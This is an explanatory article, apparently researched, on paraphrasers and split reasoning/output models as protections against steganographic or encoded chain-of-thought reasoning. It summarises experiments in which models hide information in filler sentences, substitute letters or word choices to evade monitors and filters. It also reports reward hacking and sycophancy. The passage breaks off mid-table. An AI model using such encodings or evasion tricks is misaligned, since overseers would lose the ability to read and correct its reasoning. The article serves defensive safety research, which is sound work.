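# Paraphrasers and separate reasoning and output models as protections against hidden encodings in AI reasoning

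## How hidden encodings could arise, and the two proposed protections

Reasoning models are language models that write out a long passage of working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Overseers read it, or have another model read it, for signs that the model means to cheat, deceive or sabotage. This helps only while the text carries the reasoning in a form that people understand, and some kinds of training could push a model away from that. Paraphrasers and separate output models are two proposed protections. A paraphraser is a separate model that rewrites the reasoning in other words, which destroys information hidden in the original wording. An output model takes over when the reasoning is finished and writes what users and graders see, so the pressure to look acceptable falls on a model that did not do the reasoning.

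### What a chain of thought is and why overseers read it

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and each token gets a fixed number of layers of computation. Results from a late layer can reach an early one only through the text, when the model writes a token and then reads it in the next round of computation. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that models built on the Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading systems, must therefore use the chain of thought as working memory whenever a task needs enough steps in series. They also make the empirical claim that people can by default understand what the model writes there, because training on human text leaves a strong habit of using words as people use them. Only this habit keeps the text in plain language, since the architecture does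 not require it to be readable.

The earliest chains of thought came from prompts that asked a model to think aloud. Reasoning models learn to produce them through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever it did on the attempts that earned a high reward. In the simplest version, the reward depends only on the final answer, but training also strengthens the reasoning that led to a good answer, including its wording. Korbak and colleagues liken the chain of thought to a model's internal activations because both can contain things that would lose reward if they appeared in the final output, such as an intent to misbehave.

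A model's reasoning can reveal misbehaviour. Models that exploited flaws in their training tasks have written "Let's hack" in their reasoning, and a model that fell for instructions planted on a website wrote that it was transferring money because the site had told it to. *CoT Monitoring*, a paper from OpenAI, reports that as the company scaled up reinforcement learning, its agents found more complex ways of earning reward without doing the task, and that checking their actions by hand is unlikely to keep up. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), reading the reasoning can be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls it an important part of OpenAI's safety strategy. The person or model that reads the reasoning is a monitor, and monitorability is how well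 a monitor can detect misbehaviour from the chain of thought.

Korbak and colleagues distinguish two reasons a model might write out its reasoning, necessity and propensity. On hard tasks it has to write its steps down because it cannot finish otherwise, while on easier ones it merely tends to and could stop without losing anything. Monitoring therefore looks more reliable when the writing is necessary. A model that needs the text to plan complicated sabotage cannot hide the plan by leaving it unwritten, so it would have to write it in a form that the monitor cannot read.

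### Encoded, steganographic and unfaithful reasoning

Encoded reasoning is reasoning carried by text in a form that human readers cannot understand. The encoding can be obvious, as it is when the reasoning is written in a cipher, which Karpov (2026) counts as encoded reasoning in *NEST*. In steganographic reasoning, the encoding is hidden, and the text looks like innocent reasoning about something else while it carries the real steps.

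Steganographic messaging is easier for a model than steganographic reasoning, because the model only hides information it already has and doesn't compute anything with it. In one of Karpov's tests, a model answers a question such as whether to drink coffee before or after breakfast, and the first letters of its sentences spell out a number sequence supplied in the prompt. To reason steganographically, the model would also have to work out each number while still writing about coffee. Karpov found that frontier models of early 2026 could often hide a short sequence but could not solve a problem and hide the working at the same time. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) makes much the same distinction between communication from one model to another and reasoning that stays useful to the model that wrote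 it, though it uses "encoded" and "steganographic" interchangeably for such reasoning.

A chain of thought is unfaithful when it does not reflect what actually led to the answer. Encoded reasoning is one kind of unfaithful reasoning, but most unfaithful text contains no code. A model may settle on an answer in its activations and then write a plausible justification, or write careful steps that do not affect its answer. In *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025) call reasoning steganographic if the monitor cannot detect it and it is load-bearing, meaning that the model uses the specific tokens it wrote to solve the task. Text that contributes nothing is vacuous. In internalised reasoning, which falls between these two, the model benefits from the extra rounds of computation that come with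 writing more tokens, but other tokens would have worked as well.

The test matters because a rewrite can break a code but has no effect on reasoning the model never wrote down. Oversight also doesn't need perfect faithfulness. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) explicitly drops that requirement and accepts unstated reasoning on tasks that are not dangerous. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) requires only that, when a harmful action depends on reasoning, the incriminating part appears in a form the monitor can read.

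### A worked example from 2023

In *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, Roger and Greenblatt (2023) built a small case of encoded reasoning that still shows the mechanism better than most later work. They used GPT-3.5-Turbo, which is many generations behind current systems, so the result is outdated as evidence of what models can do.

The task rewarded sycophancy, or telling users what they already believe. The model had to answer a political question in line with the user's own politics, which the user's biography revealed only indirectly. For example, if a user was born in 1950 and liked the president elected when they were 22, the model had to work out that the election was in 1972, recall that the Republican Richard Nixon won it, and infer that the user was probably conservative. GPT-3.5-Turbo could not do this without writing out the steps. After fine-tuning on 2,000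 examples that gave only the answer, it matched the user's views 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. When fine-tuned to write out the steps, it could do the task, but anyone reading them would see it working out what the user wanted to hear.

Roger and Greenblatt then trained the model to use a code. They assigned a bland opening sentence to each of the 18 presidential elections, from 1952 to 2020, that the biographies referred to. For 1972 it was "To finalize my beliefs, I will deliberate over the matter at hand". In the training examples, the model opened with the sentence for the right year and then immediately gave the answer. The sentence looks like filler to a reader, but once the model has written it, the model can recover the year from it and use its next computations to work out the party and whether the user approved. Agreement with the user rose to 80%.

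In a control run, a model trained to start with one of the 18 openings picked at random did no better than answering directly. The gain therefore came from the model's choice of opening, not from the extra tokens it had to compute over. The code was not easy to learn, and in 2 of the 6 fine-tuning runs the model never came to use it accurately. The 80% is an average over all six runs, so the successful ones must have averaged more than that.

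The experiment doesn't show whether a model would ever invent a code itself, because Roger and Greenblatt wrote the codebook and taught it by example. They argue that reinforcement learning could produce one unaided, because it can reinforce behaviour that is rare in human text, much as the Go program AlphaGo came to play better than the games it had learned from. That argument is a reason to look for such codes, but it doesn't show that they arise. A model that can only use readable text has to expose its reasoning after each pass through its layers. With a good code, Roger and Greenblatt point out, the hidden computation could run for as many steps as the number of layers multiplied by the number of tokens.

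### Pressures that could produce encodings

A model earns more reward by using a hidden code when training rewards correct answers but penalizes writing out the steps towards them. Training can penalize those steps in several ways.

Penalties on the reasoning text are the most direct way hidden encodings could arise. A developer might want to keep offensive content out of the reasoning, or might see a model planning to cheat and try to stop it by penalizing the plan. Skaf and colleagues tested the effect of such penalties without ever telling the model to hide anything. Their reward was the task score minus a penalty, r = r_task − p_CoT, and the penalty came from a simple filter that searched the chain of thought for forbidden strings.

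In the mildest of the three experiments, a small open model, Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, multiplied numbers while a filter banned the asterisk. The model switched to "times". When the filter banned that and some other words, it switched to a centred dot. When the list grew to about 70 synonyms, it used a Unicode character that looks like an asterisk but was not on the list. None of these substitutions would fool a human reader, so this is evasion of a filter. The second task comes closer to a code. The model had to track a coin through a series of flips without writing "heads", "tails" or their abbreviations, and in successful runs it wrote "R" and "L" instead (other runs settled on other letters). The model relied on these letters to get the answer. Forcing the entry for the first flip to a fixed letter, whatever the true state of the coin, cut accuracy from 98% to about 55%, close to chance,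 while forcing only the label "Flip 1:" changed nothing. In a third task, on stories about what characters know and believe, a penalty on certain names taught a 7-billion-parameter model to use stand-ins, and it also did so for names that had not appeared in training.

This is good evidence that penalties on reasoning text can leave the reasoning in place and change only its vocabulary, but weak evidence about how readily a model finds a real code. The researchers had to penalise answers shorter than 30 tokens, because the easiest way to avoid forbidden words is to stop writing. One of the three runs in the final coin experiment converged within six hours. *Can LLMs learn Steganographic Reasoning via RL?*, an earlier write-up of results that went into the paper, says the outcome was difficult to achieve because the model either never stumbled on a code worth reinforcing or found some other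 way to game the monitor.

Developers know about this danger, and Korbak, Carroll and Baker restate OpenAI's commitment not to put optimisation pressure directly on the chains of thought of its frontier reasoning models. Developers have nevertheless exposed chains of thought to such pressure by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* recounts how a technical error exposed the reasoning to the reward function in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes. The same error affected two earlier models. OpenAI has also accidentally graded chains of thought during training, and concluded that this probably did little harm to monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* found OpenAI's evidence largely reassuring, enough to remove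 about 80% of the added concern. In its post on Anthropic, Redwood also expects this sort of training to act mostly on propensity, so that a model stops writing down thoughts it can do without, which takes less skill than thinking hard in secret.

Penalties on length are a second pressure. Long reasoning is slow and expensive, so developers have a reason to reward brevity, and Roger and Greenblatt list length as one reason training might penalise intermediate steps. A model could shorten its reasoning by letting a few tokens stand for many steps, and with enough training this might become a private shorthand. It could also leave steps out, a simpler outcome that Korbak and colleagues worry about. The argument that length penalties lead to codes rests on incentives, and no experiment like the coin experiment supports it.

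The remaining pressure acts on the reasoning indirectly, through training on the output. Graders may score only the final output and punish one that looks bad, for instance because it admits to a shortcut. In an ordinary reasoning model, the same weights produce the reasoning and the output, so what the model learns about one can carry over to the other (feedback spillover). *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists these shared weights among the possible causes of lost monitorability, alongside pressure from monitors and accidental grading. In the Redwood post on Anthropic, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that something like spillover explains more than accidental grading does. He thinks Anthropic's models write down less of their reasoning than OpenAI's because they don't distinguish strongly between the space for thinking and the output, and sometimes think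 in the output. This pressure seems more likely to make a model omit reasoning than encode it, at least where the model can manage without writing the reasoning down.

Codes might develop even without any penalty. Reward based only on outcomes does not encourage legible reasoning, and Korbak and colleagues cite older experiments in which such training made language models drift away from readable English. Anwar and colleagues reproduce a passage of reasoning from OpenAI's model o3 and cannot tell whether its peculiar word choices are harmless or an attempt at encoding.

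### The three-part arrangement

The paraphraser has the longer record of testing, since Roger and Greenblatt proposed and measured it in the same 2023 paper as their demonstration. For the split into two models, lukemarks, jacob_drori and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT (Research Note)*, credit Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, and they test a simplified version of his proposal. They call the halves the mind and the face. An earlier name for the mind was the shoggoth, after a shapeless monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction. The full arrangement puts the paraphraser between the two halves, and a task passes through it in this order:

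1. The reasoning model receives the task and writes the chain of thought, and nothing else. Its reward should depend on whether the task succeeds, with no marks for tone or presentation.
2. The paraphraser rewrites that text, keeping the meaning and changing the words. It is frozen, so the training that shapes the other two models cannot teach it to cooperate with them. Later steps see only the rewritten text. If the paraphraser works piece by piece, that includes the reasoning model's own later steps.
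3. The output model reads the rewritten reasoning and writes what users and graders see. Any penalty for how the output looks trains this model alone.

The paraphraser targets codes in the wording, whatever training pressure produced them. It doesn't remove a penalty on forbidden words or length, but tries to stop the code from working as a way around it. In the 2023 example, a paraphraser might turn the sentences for 1972 and 1976 into much the same thing, such as "I will think about this before answering". The year would be lost, and the model would be back to guessing. In Roger and Greenblatt's tests, under the right conditions, at most about 3 bits of hidden information per kilobyte of text survived paraphrasing. The letters in the coin experiment look like a harder case, because a paraphraser that took "R" for an ordinary label would probably copy it and leave the code intact.

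The output model addresses the pressure to look acceptable, because the weights that learn to write polite, presentable answers are not the weights that reason. The split may also make developers less likely to penalize the reasoning text. Korbak and colleagues warn that showing chains of thought to users could create strong pressure to make them look safe. If users read only the output model's text, a developer has less commercial reason to polish the reasoning. The split does not protect against a bug like the one at Anthropic, where the reward function receives text that it should not have access to. Only careful engineering of the training environments prevents that.

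Neither protection makes the other redundant. The split alone doesn't stop the reasoning model from drifting into shorthand, with or without a length penalty, and reading that shorthand back. With only the paraphraser, the same weights still produce both the reasoning and the output. As the model learns not to mention the shortcut in its outputs, it may stop mentioning it in its reasoning too, and a faithful paraphrase would also leave it out.

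## How a paraphraser works inside reinforcement learning

Roger and Greenblatt tested their paraphraser on finished text and left reinforcement learning to future work. For now, we have to infer a paraphraser's effects during training from the training objective. The inference is easiest when one model writes both the reasoning and the answer, with the paraphraser between the two.

### One training episode

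The model receives a task x and writes its reasoning, z. The paraphraser, whose weights never change, reads z and writes another version, z′. The training software then replaces z with z′ in the model's context, so the model writes its answer y from x and z′ alone. A grader scores the answer, and that score is the reward.

Let π(z | x) be the probability that the model writes z when given x, and P(z′ | z) the probability that the paraphraser turns z into z′. Training tries to raise the expected reward J over all three random draws (the sign ~ means "drawn from"):

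J = E[ r(x, y) ], where z ~ π(· | x), z′ ~ P(· | z) and y ~ π(· | x, z′)

The probability of the whole episode is the product π(z | x) · P(z′ | z) · π(y | x, z′). Policy-gradient methods, the usual way to train language models by reinforcement, take the logarithm of this product, find how it changes with the model's weights, and multiply the result by the reward. The logarithm turns the product into a sum of three terms. The middle term, log P(z′ | z), doesn't contain the model's weights, so its gradient is zero and it drops out:

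∇J = E[ r(x, y) · ( ∇ log π(z | x) + ∇ log π(y | x, z′) ) ]

In practice, developers subtract a baseline from the reward, such as the average score of other attempts at the same task. This reduces noise in the gradient estimate without changing its expected value.

The paraphraser is therefore part of the environment. No gradient passes through it, so training gives no direct information about which change of wording would have produced a better rewrite. Training can only sample different wordings and score the results. But every word of z still gets credit for the reward, including words the paraphraser removed, because the first term in the gradient covers all of the original reasoning.

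An implementation has to keep z and z′ separate. It computes the probability of z in the context where the model wrote z, and the probability of y in the context where z′ has replaced z. Mistakenly using z′ in the first term would train the model to imitate the paraphraser's prose.

### What the reward favours

Let Q(x, z) be the expected reward once the model has written reasoning z for prompt x, averaged over the possible rewrites and answers. The reasoning part of the gradient is then E[ Q(x, z) · ∇ log π(z | x) ], so training favors one piece of reasoning over another only if its Q is higher, whether or not it contains a code.

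Suppose two pieces of reasoning differ only in a coded sentence, and the paraphraser gives both the same rewrites with the same probabilities. The answer then cannot depend on which one the model wrote, so Q is the same for both. In the election example, the openings for 1972 and 1976 would have the same Q, so using the code would not increase the reward. Training would not penalize the code, but it would not create or maintain one either.

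Few rewrites will be that thorough, and a partial leak still increases reward. In the 2023 experiment, the code raised agreement with the user from 54% to 80%. If a paraphraser let the year through one time in ten, and the model otherwise did as well as without a code, agreement would be 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 54, or 56.6%. The code's advantage would shrink from 26 points to 2.6. Other influences on the wording may drown out this weaker signal, but reinforcement learning can amplify small advantages over enough episodes, and the model might also find wordings that get more of the code past the paraphraser.

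Paraphrasing is also expected to discourage private shorthand. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* explains that if a model drifts into shorthand that the paraphraser can't interpret, the content may be lost, which makes the answers worse and lowers the reward. Training then favors plain language, although nobody grades the text for readability. This seems better than rewarding readable reasoning directly. In comments on the forum LessWrong, abramdemski points out that a judge of readability can miss subtle patterns that help the model and mean nothing to people, so reasoning full of them could still look fine. A paraphraser can remove such patterns without detecting them.

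This second effect depends on how the paraphraser treats text that it can't make sense of. If it garbles or drops the text, the model loses reward. If it copies an unfamiliar string unchanged, the pressure towards plain language disappears. The paraphraser may also understand text that people can't. If it can correctly expand a shorthand, the reasoning model loses no reward for using it, even if a human reader would be lost.

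### Where the rewriting happens

A single rewrite before the answer protects only the step from the reasoning to the answer, because the model still reads its own original words while it reasons. In the sycophancy task, a model could open with the coded sentence for 1972, read the year back a few lines later, work out the user's politics in its next computations, and end with a mild remark that option B seems preferable. The paraphraser would pass on the preference for B. The answer would earn its reward, and since the credit covers all of z, training would reinforce the code too. A single rewrite would have caught the code in Roger and Greenblatt's demonstration only because the answer came straight after the coded sentence, whereas reasoning models often write thousands of words before they answer.

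Rewriting each chunk before the reasoning continues closes most of this gap, and Roger and Greenblatt imagined the defence working this way for long chains of thought. The model writes a first chunk z₁, the paraphraser turns it into z₁′, the model writes z₂ after reading only x and z₁′, and so on. The gradient has one term for each chunk, ∇ log π(zₖ | x, z₁′, …, zₖ₋₁′), and each chunk can affect later steps only through its rewrite. The inside of a chunk stays unprotected, because the model still reads its own words there. If the paraphraser rewrites a 10,000-token chain every 200 tokens, the longest stretch of uninterrupted hidden computation falls from 10,000 tokens to 200, except where hidden information survives a rewrite.

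Shorter chunks would be safer, but they are hard to cut. In the discussion below the LessWrong version of *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?*, a report on an Anthropic experiment, the experimenter wanted to paraphrase after roughly every big paragraph, since a single equation on its own line leaves a paraphraser little to reword. He knew of no clean way to find those breaks without first training the model to mark them. The model also picks up some of the style of each paraphrased paragraph it reads and uses it in the next one, which is then paraphrased too. Over many rounds, this may make the reasoning worse for reasons unrelated to hidden codes. In a first rough test, asking Claude to put its thoughts into marked blocks lowered its accuracy on mathematics problems, even without paraphrasing.

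One commenter proposed getting Claude used to such interruptions by training it to solve problems while a paraphraser keeps rewriting its chain of thought. The experimenter suggested a version that needs less compute and no reinforcement learning. It would split finished reasoning into chunks, rewrite a random number of them starting with the first, tag the original and rewritten chunks differently, and fine-tune the model on the result. The format would already be familiar when a paraphraser later interrupted the model's reasoning. He also warned that the model might learn to read the rewritten version of a code.

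A developer can also rewrite the reasoning after it is finished and use it as fine-tuning data. In *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?*, Anthropic tested whether an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet relied on a code in its reasoning. Anthropic took 10,000 of the model's correct solutions to mathematics problems, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrite the reasoning, and fine-tuned the base model of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the rewrites and the final answers. The same procedure could be used for training. A developer would train one model by reinforcement learning without a paraphraser, rewrite its best reasoning, and fine-tune a fresh model on the rewrites. This is simpler than rewriting inside the loop because the paraphraser handles each text once and doesn't interrupt the model while it reasons.

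But the fresh model then writes and reads its own words with no paraphraser present, so it can develop a new code if it goes through more reinforcement learning. Some of the old code may also survive the paraphrasing. Suppose the first model always put an equation after a numbered list and some other kind of step after a bulleted list. If the paraphraser swapped the two list types every time, the fresh model could learn the same signal with the list types reversed. The paraphraser would break the link if it used bullets everywhere or chose the list type at random. One commenter on LessWrong thought that a paraphraser that sees the whole text at once is more likely to make such consistent swaps than one that works chunk by chunk. The experimenter agreed that it was unclear how close real paraphrases come to a reversible swap.

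### What the paraphraser needs

The paraphraser has to stay frozen while the model trains. If its weights were updated using the same reward, the gradient would also include the term r(x, y) · ∇ log P(z′ | z). Training would then favour rewrites that keep whatever helps the answer earn reward, including any code the model uses.

A paraphraser that stays frozen during reinforcement learning can still be trained beforehand. Roger and Greenblatt assume the opposite order, in which a developer freezes the reasoning model and then trains the paraphraser to adapt to the model's strategies. They leave out attacks that such training would fix, such as jailbreaks and answer formats that a particular paraphraser happens to handle badly. In reinforcement learning, the paraphraser stays fixed while the model makes many attempts, any of which might produce one of those formats. Their measurements of how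 much hidden information remains after paraphrasing therefore don't apply directly to a training run.

A paraphraser also has to be too weak to read the code and reproduce it. In most of their experiments, Roger and Greenblatt paired encoders based on GPT-4 with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the paraphraser. But weak models can be hard to use as paraphrasers. The Anthropic experimenter wanted to use Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, but had great difficulty getting it to rewrite long texts, so he used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead. A commenter objected that this model was so similar to Claude 3.7 Sonnet that it might share the same code and preserve it. The experimenter replied that this would very much surprise him, but agreed that the choice was not ideal.

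This problem could grow as models improve. Roger and Greenblatt warn that the best models may one day be far more capable than the best model that can't do steganography, so that the weaker model can no longer rewrite the stronger one's text without spoiling it. In reinforcement learning, this would lower the quality of some answers and also push the model towards simpler reasoning, because the model would lose reward when its reasoning was correct but too advanced for the paraphraser to rewrite accurately. A developer might accept that for the sake of oversight, but it would limit what the model can learn.

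The paraphraser's wording should be random, because if it always rewrote the same text the same way, the reasoning model could learn the mapping. Roger and Greenblatt sampled rewrites at temperature 1, as did Anthropic. At this setting, a model draws each word according to its own probabilities instead of always taking the most likely one. Randomness also makes the reward noisier, because the same reasoning can succeed or fail depending on how it is rewritten. Sampling several rewrites of each text and averaging the scores of the resulting answers would reduce the noise.

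Standardised formatting also helps by making initially different texts look the same. Anthropic told its paraphraser to follow standard rules and to use common formats such as English and LaTeX (the usual notation for typeset mathematics). The common formats were meant to protect performance, since models learn less easily from text in styles that were rare in their earlier training.

abramdemski argues that a paraphraser needs very good coverage of the different ways to express the same content, and that its input must not be able to steer it. This last requirement is the hardest to check. Paraphrasers are language models, which may respond to patterns that people can't read, much as image recognisers can respond to tiny changes in a picture. If some odd phrase made the paraphraser copy the next sentence word for word, the reasoning model could find that phrase by trial and error, without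 access to the paraphraser's weights or any plan to deceive.

### Preserving meaning and removing information

Roger and Greenblatt wrote two instructions for their paraphraser. The first was to change the format and phrasing but keep all the information in the text. The second was to rephrase the text but keep only what was relevant to answering the question, which the paraphraser was also shown. In one of their test codes, the model begins by claiming to be a chatbot of a certain age, and the age stands for the hidden message. The paraphraser should keep the age under the first instruction, because it is information, but leave it out under the second, because it is irrelevant to the question.

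The second instruction removes more, but text that is irrelevant to the question can still matter to an overseer. For example, a model asked to fix a program might write in its reasoning that it will hide a shortcut from the user. That remark may not help with the fix, so a paraphraser could reasonably drop it. A monitor should therefore read the original reasoning as well as the rewrite.

Standardising can also damage the meaning. In one of Anthropic's published examples, the model correctly calculates the cosecant of 330 degrees as −2 and writes that it will double-check. The paraphraser replaces this hesitation with a stock phrase that means the result is wrong. This removes any code hidden in the choice between "hang on" and another hesitation, but it also gives the model a reason to doubt a correct result. To catch larger failures, Anthropic discarded the roughly one in ten rewrites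 that were more than 25% longer or shorter than the original, but a length check wouldn't catch this error.

A paraphraser can also improve the reasoning. In an example from Roger and Greenblatt, the original text gives the product of 1/52 and 1/4 as 1/20, and the paraphrase corrects this to 1/208. In reinforcement learning, a correction like this could earn the model a reward despite its mistake, so training would not discourage such mistakes. The risk is greater if the paraphraser sees the question, because it can then solve part of the problem itself.

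A developer has to decide how much accuracy to give up to remove a given amount of hidden information. Careful prompting can't avoid this tradeoff, because changing the wording can also change the content.

One way to ease the conflict is to change the text that the paraphraser receives. Roger and Greenblatt suggest penalising text that looks hard to paraphrase, such as an unusual example where a standard one would do. But penalising the text of a chain of thought during training is the kind of pressure that can produce codes in the first place. abramdemski suggests rewarding reasoning that stays useful after paraphrasing, which the objective J already does, or punishing reasoning whose value depends heavily on the exact paraphrase. This looks safer because the reward or penalty depends only on the answers the reasoning leads to.

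### Missing training runs

As of October 2026, there seems to be no published run in which a reasoning model was trained by reinforcement learning while a paraphraser rewrote its chain of thought. A developer may have tried this without saying so. The *Roadmap* (October 2025) says that few of the proposed techniques for preventing encoded reasoning have been tested empirically. Claims about how a paraphraser affects training are therefore predictions. The argument that a code earns no reward if the paraphraser fully scrambles it is close to a proof, but it is not known how close a real paraphraser comes to fully scrambling a code, or whether it would keep doing so throughout a long run.

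The closest case the *Roadmap* cites is an experiment by Mathew and colleagues, who trained two language models against a paraphraser that was supposed to stop them from passing hidden messages to each other. With enough training pressure, the messages got through. The experiment shows that a paraphraser used during training can fail when the reward depends on getting past it. Because it tested messages between models, it doesn't show that a single model would develop a code for its own reasoning.

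Skaf and colleagues' coin-flip task, in which a model came to rely on substitute letters, would be a good place to start. Repeating the runs with the paraphraser rewriting the reasoning after every few flips would show whether it breaks the substitution or copies the letters.

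## How much hidden information survives a paraphrase

How much a paraphraser helps during training depends on how much of a hidden code survives each rewrite. Roger and Greenblatt tested this in 2023 and found that about 3 bits per kilobyte of text survived, though this result depends on the test conditions. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so 3 bits are enough to pick out one of eight options.

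### The test

Roger and Greenblatt didn't wait for a model to invent a code. They wrote the strongest codes they could, using programs that could call language models as often as they liked, and checked how much of a known message was left after a rewrite. Each trial has four steps:

1. An encoder receives a question and a random string of bits, such as 0110. It answers the question and hides the string in its answer.
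2. A paraphraser, which doesn't know the string or the code, rewrites the answer.
3. A decoder, which does know the code, reads the question and the rewritten answer and tries to recover the string.
4. A judge scores the quality of the answer before and after the rewrite.

Without the last step, the encoder could hide a great deal simply by writing gibberish, and the paraphraser could remove everything hidden simply by deleting the answer. Roger and Greenblatt reason that training would select against a model whose code made its answers noticeably worse, so a code only counts as a threat if the answers stay good.

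The researchers took about 250 questions from each of two collections, AlpacaEval and AQUA-RAT. AlpacaEval has open-ended requests, such as turning two passages into a story, which leave many places to hide information. AQUA-RAT has mathematics problems, where the answers are more constrained. GPT-4 judged each answer against a reference answer. On the mathematics problems, it judged only how good the working seemed, because a paraphraser can too easily copy a final answer.

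The researchers tested six codes. For four of them, they told GPT-4 or GPT-3.5-Turbo what to hide. One code had the model open with one of 16 stock sentences (4 bits), and another had it claim to be a chatbot of a certain age from 0 to 63 (6 bits). Two let the model hide six characters (30 bits) using any method, either with or without planning a scheme first. The remaining two codes adapted watermarking, which nudges a model's choice of words so that software can later detect a pattern. Watermarking needs access to the model's word probabilities, so the researchers used the open model Llama-2-7B-Chat for these codes. GPT-3.5-Turbo did all the paraphrasing.

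### From decoding rates to bits

Let n be the length of the hidden string in bits, and f the fraction of trials in which the decoder recovers the whole string exactly. Roger and Greenblatt estimate the channel capacity, meaning the average number of bits recovered per answer, as

C = n − f log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) log₂((2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f))

The first term is the decoder's uncertainty before decoding, when all 2ⁿ strings are equally likely. The other two terms subtract the uncertainty that remains afterward. The decoded string is correct with probability f. Otherwise, the formula treats the other 2ⁿ − 1 strings as equally likely to be the true one.

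In the code with 16 opening sentences, n = 4. A decoder that guesses at random is right one time in 16, so f = 1/16. The two subtracted terms are then 0.25 and 3.75, and C = 0. If the decoder is right half the time, the terms are 0.5 and about 2.45, and C is about 1.05 bits. This is about one bit less than f × n, which is 2 bits, because nothing indicates which of the decoder's readings are correct. For long strings this difference is small relative to n, and C is close to f × n.

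The formula counts a string only if every bit is correct, so it can underestimate the leak. Suppose three of the four bits always arrive and the fourth is random. The decoder gets the whole string right half the time, so the formula gives 1.05 bits even though 3 arrived. Roger and Greenblatt acknowledge this problem and tried two alternatives, one that treats each bit as a separate channel and one that counts how many bits flipped. These gave different numbers for some codes but didn't change the overall conclusion.

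### What got through in 2023

Before paraphrasing, some codes carried several bits per answer without making the answers noticeably worse. After paraphrasing, codes almost always carried less than 2 bits per answer. GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to the mathematics problems averaged about 750 bytes (roughly one byte per character). Two bits in 750 bytes is 2.7 bits per kilobyte, which rounds to the headline figure of 3. Paraphrasing also lowered answer quality somewhat, mainly on AlpacaEval.

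Context-aware paraphrasing, in which the paraphraser sees the question and keeps only what is relevant to it, removed considerably more hidden information than plain paraphrasing, especially from codes that insert irrelevant material, such as the chatbot's age. Roger and Greenblatt's figure of 3 bits per kilobyte applies to context-aware paraphrasing combined with a penalty for answers that look abnormal, not to simply asking a model to reword a text.

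The codes that best survived the paraphraser let the model hide six characters in any way. In one example, the model had to combine two passages about a girl walking home from school, and it set the story in a town called NNOLMH. The paraphraser reworded the whole story but kept the town's name, as a competent paraphraser should if the town is real. Each of the six characters had 32 possible values, so the name carried 30 bits, and all of them survived.

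An average can hide leaks like this. By the formula, a 30-bit string that survives intact in 8% of answers and is lost in the rest averages 2 bits per answer. An overseer might worry much more about a complete message in one answer out of twelve than about 2 bits in every answer.

To catch such cases, the researchers had GPT-3.5-Turbo rate how suspicious each answer looked and penalised answers with high ratings. This was effective against blatant codes. They then let the encoder run the same kind of check on its own answers and replace any suspicious one with an ordinary answer. With this change, an average of 2 bits per answer survived the paraphraser, with no suspicion penalty and only a small loss of quality.

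Roger and Greenblatt explain the paraphraser's difficulty with a rough calculation. They assume that the decoder and the paraphraser each detect a hidden message with probability q, independently of each other. The message gets through when the decoder detects it and the paraphraser misses it, so about n × q × (1 − q) of its n bits survive. If the message has 30 bits and each detects it 90% of the time, about 2.7 bits survive.

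A context-aware paraphraser might also remove codes by ignoring the answer and solving the problem itself. In that case it would be useless as a protection, because the developer would only be getting the weaker model's work. The researchers tested this on AQUA-RAT, where GPT-4 was clearly better than GPT-3.5-Turbo. They compared the paraphrases with several cruder ways of removing information:

- deleting GPT-4's working and keeping only its final answer
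- putting the same stock working in front of every final answer
- having GPT-3.5-Turbo write new working and then swapping in GPT-4's final answer
- giving GPT-3.5-Turbo the final answer as a hint and asking for completely new working

The context-aware paraphrases beat all of these and kept almost all of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5-Turbo. This is good evidence that the paraphraser used GPT-4's reasoning, though it relies on another model's judgment of how the working looked. The researchers couldn't run the same check on AlpacaEval because the two models' scores were too close.

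### Later measurements

Two papers from 2026 suggest that the 2023 figure somewhat overstates how well an ordinary paraphraser removes hidden information. Shportko (2026), in *Kolmogorov Complexity Bounds for LLM Steganography and a Perplexity-Based Detection Proxy*, had Claude Sonnet 4 hide one of eight colours, or 3 bits, in each sentence. To encode red, for example, the model changed "months of effort" to "months of bloodshed and effort". A separate model instance identified the colour correctly in 95.7% of sentences before paraphrasing and 54.8% afterwards, compared with 12.5% expected from guessing.

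Shportko uses the capacity formula to convert this to about 39 bits per kilobyte before paraphrasing and 14 after. These figures are rough, because he measures n per kilobyte and f per sentence. Applying the formula to single sentences, with n = 3, gives about 2.6 bits before and 0.74 after. For sentences of about 70 characters, like the one about bloodshed, 0.74 bits per sentence is around 10 bits per kilobyte, still more than three times the 2023 figure. But nobody scored the quality of the texts, and a report that mentions bloodshed for no reason would probably fail a check for suspicious answers. The same model family encoded, paraphrased and decoded the texts, so the paraphraser wasn't weaker than the encoder.

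Anwar and colleagues planted simpler codes. They fine-tuned an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, to write summaries of loan applications that secretly encoded whether the applicant was English or Welsh, and to decode each summary into a decision to accept or reject. The decision depended entirely on nationality, so each summary carried one hidden bit. The original model, without fine-tuning, then paraphrased the summaries under two prompts, one adapted from Anthropic's and a more aggressive one with instructions to break up any pattern in formatting, word choice or sentence structure. The table gives the decoder's accuracy for the four codes that used format or wording, with the bits per summary from the capacity formula (n = 1) in brackets.

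| Code | Original | Adapted Anthropic prompt | Aggressive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headings in capitals or lower case | 100% (1 bit) | 100% (1 bit) | 61% (0.04) |
| Numbered or dashed lists | 100% (1 bit) | 96% (0.76) | 74% (0.17) |
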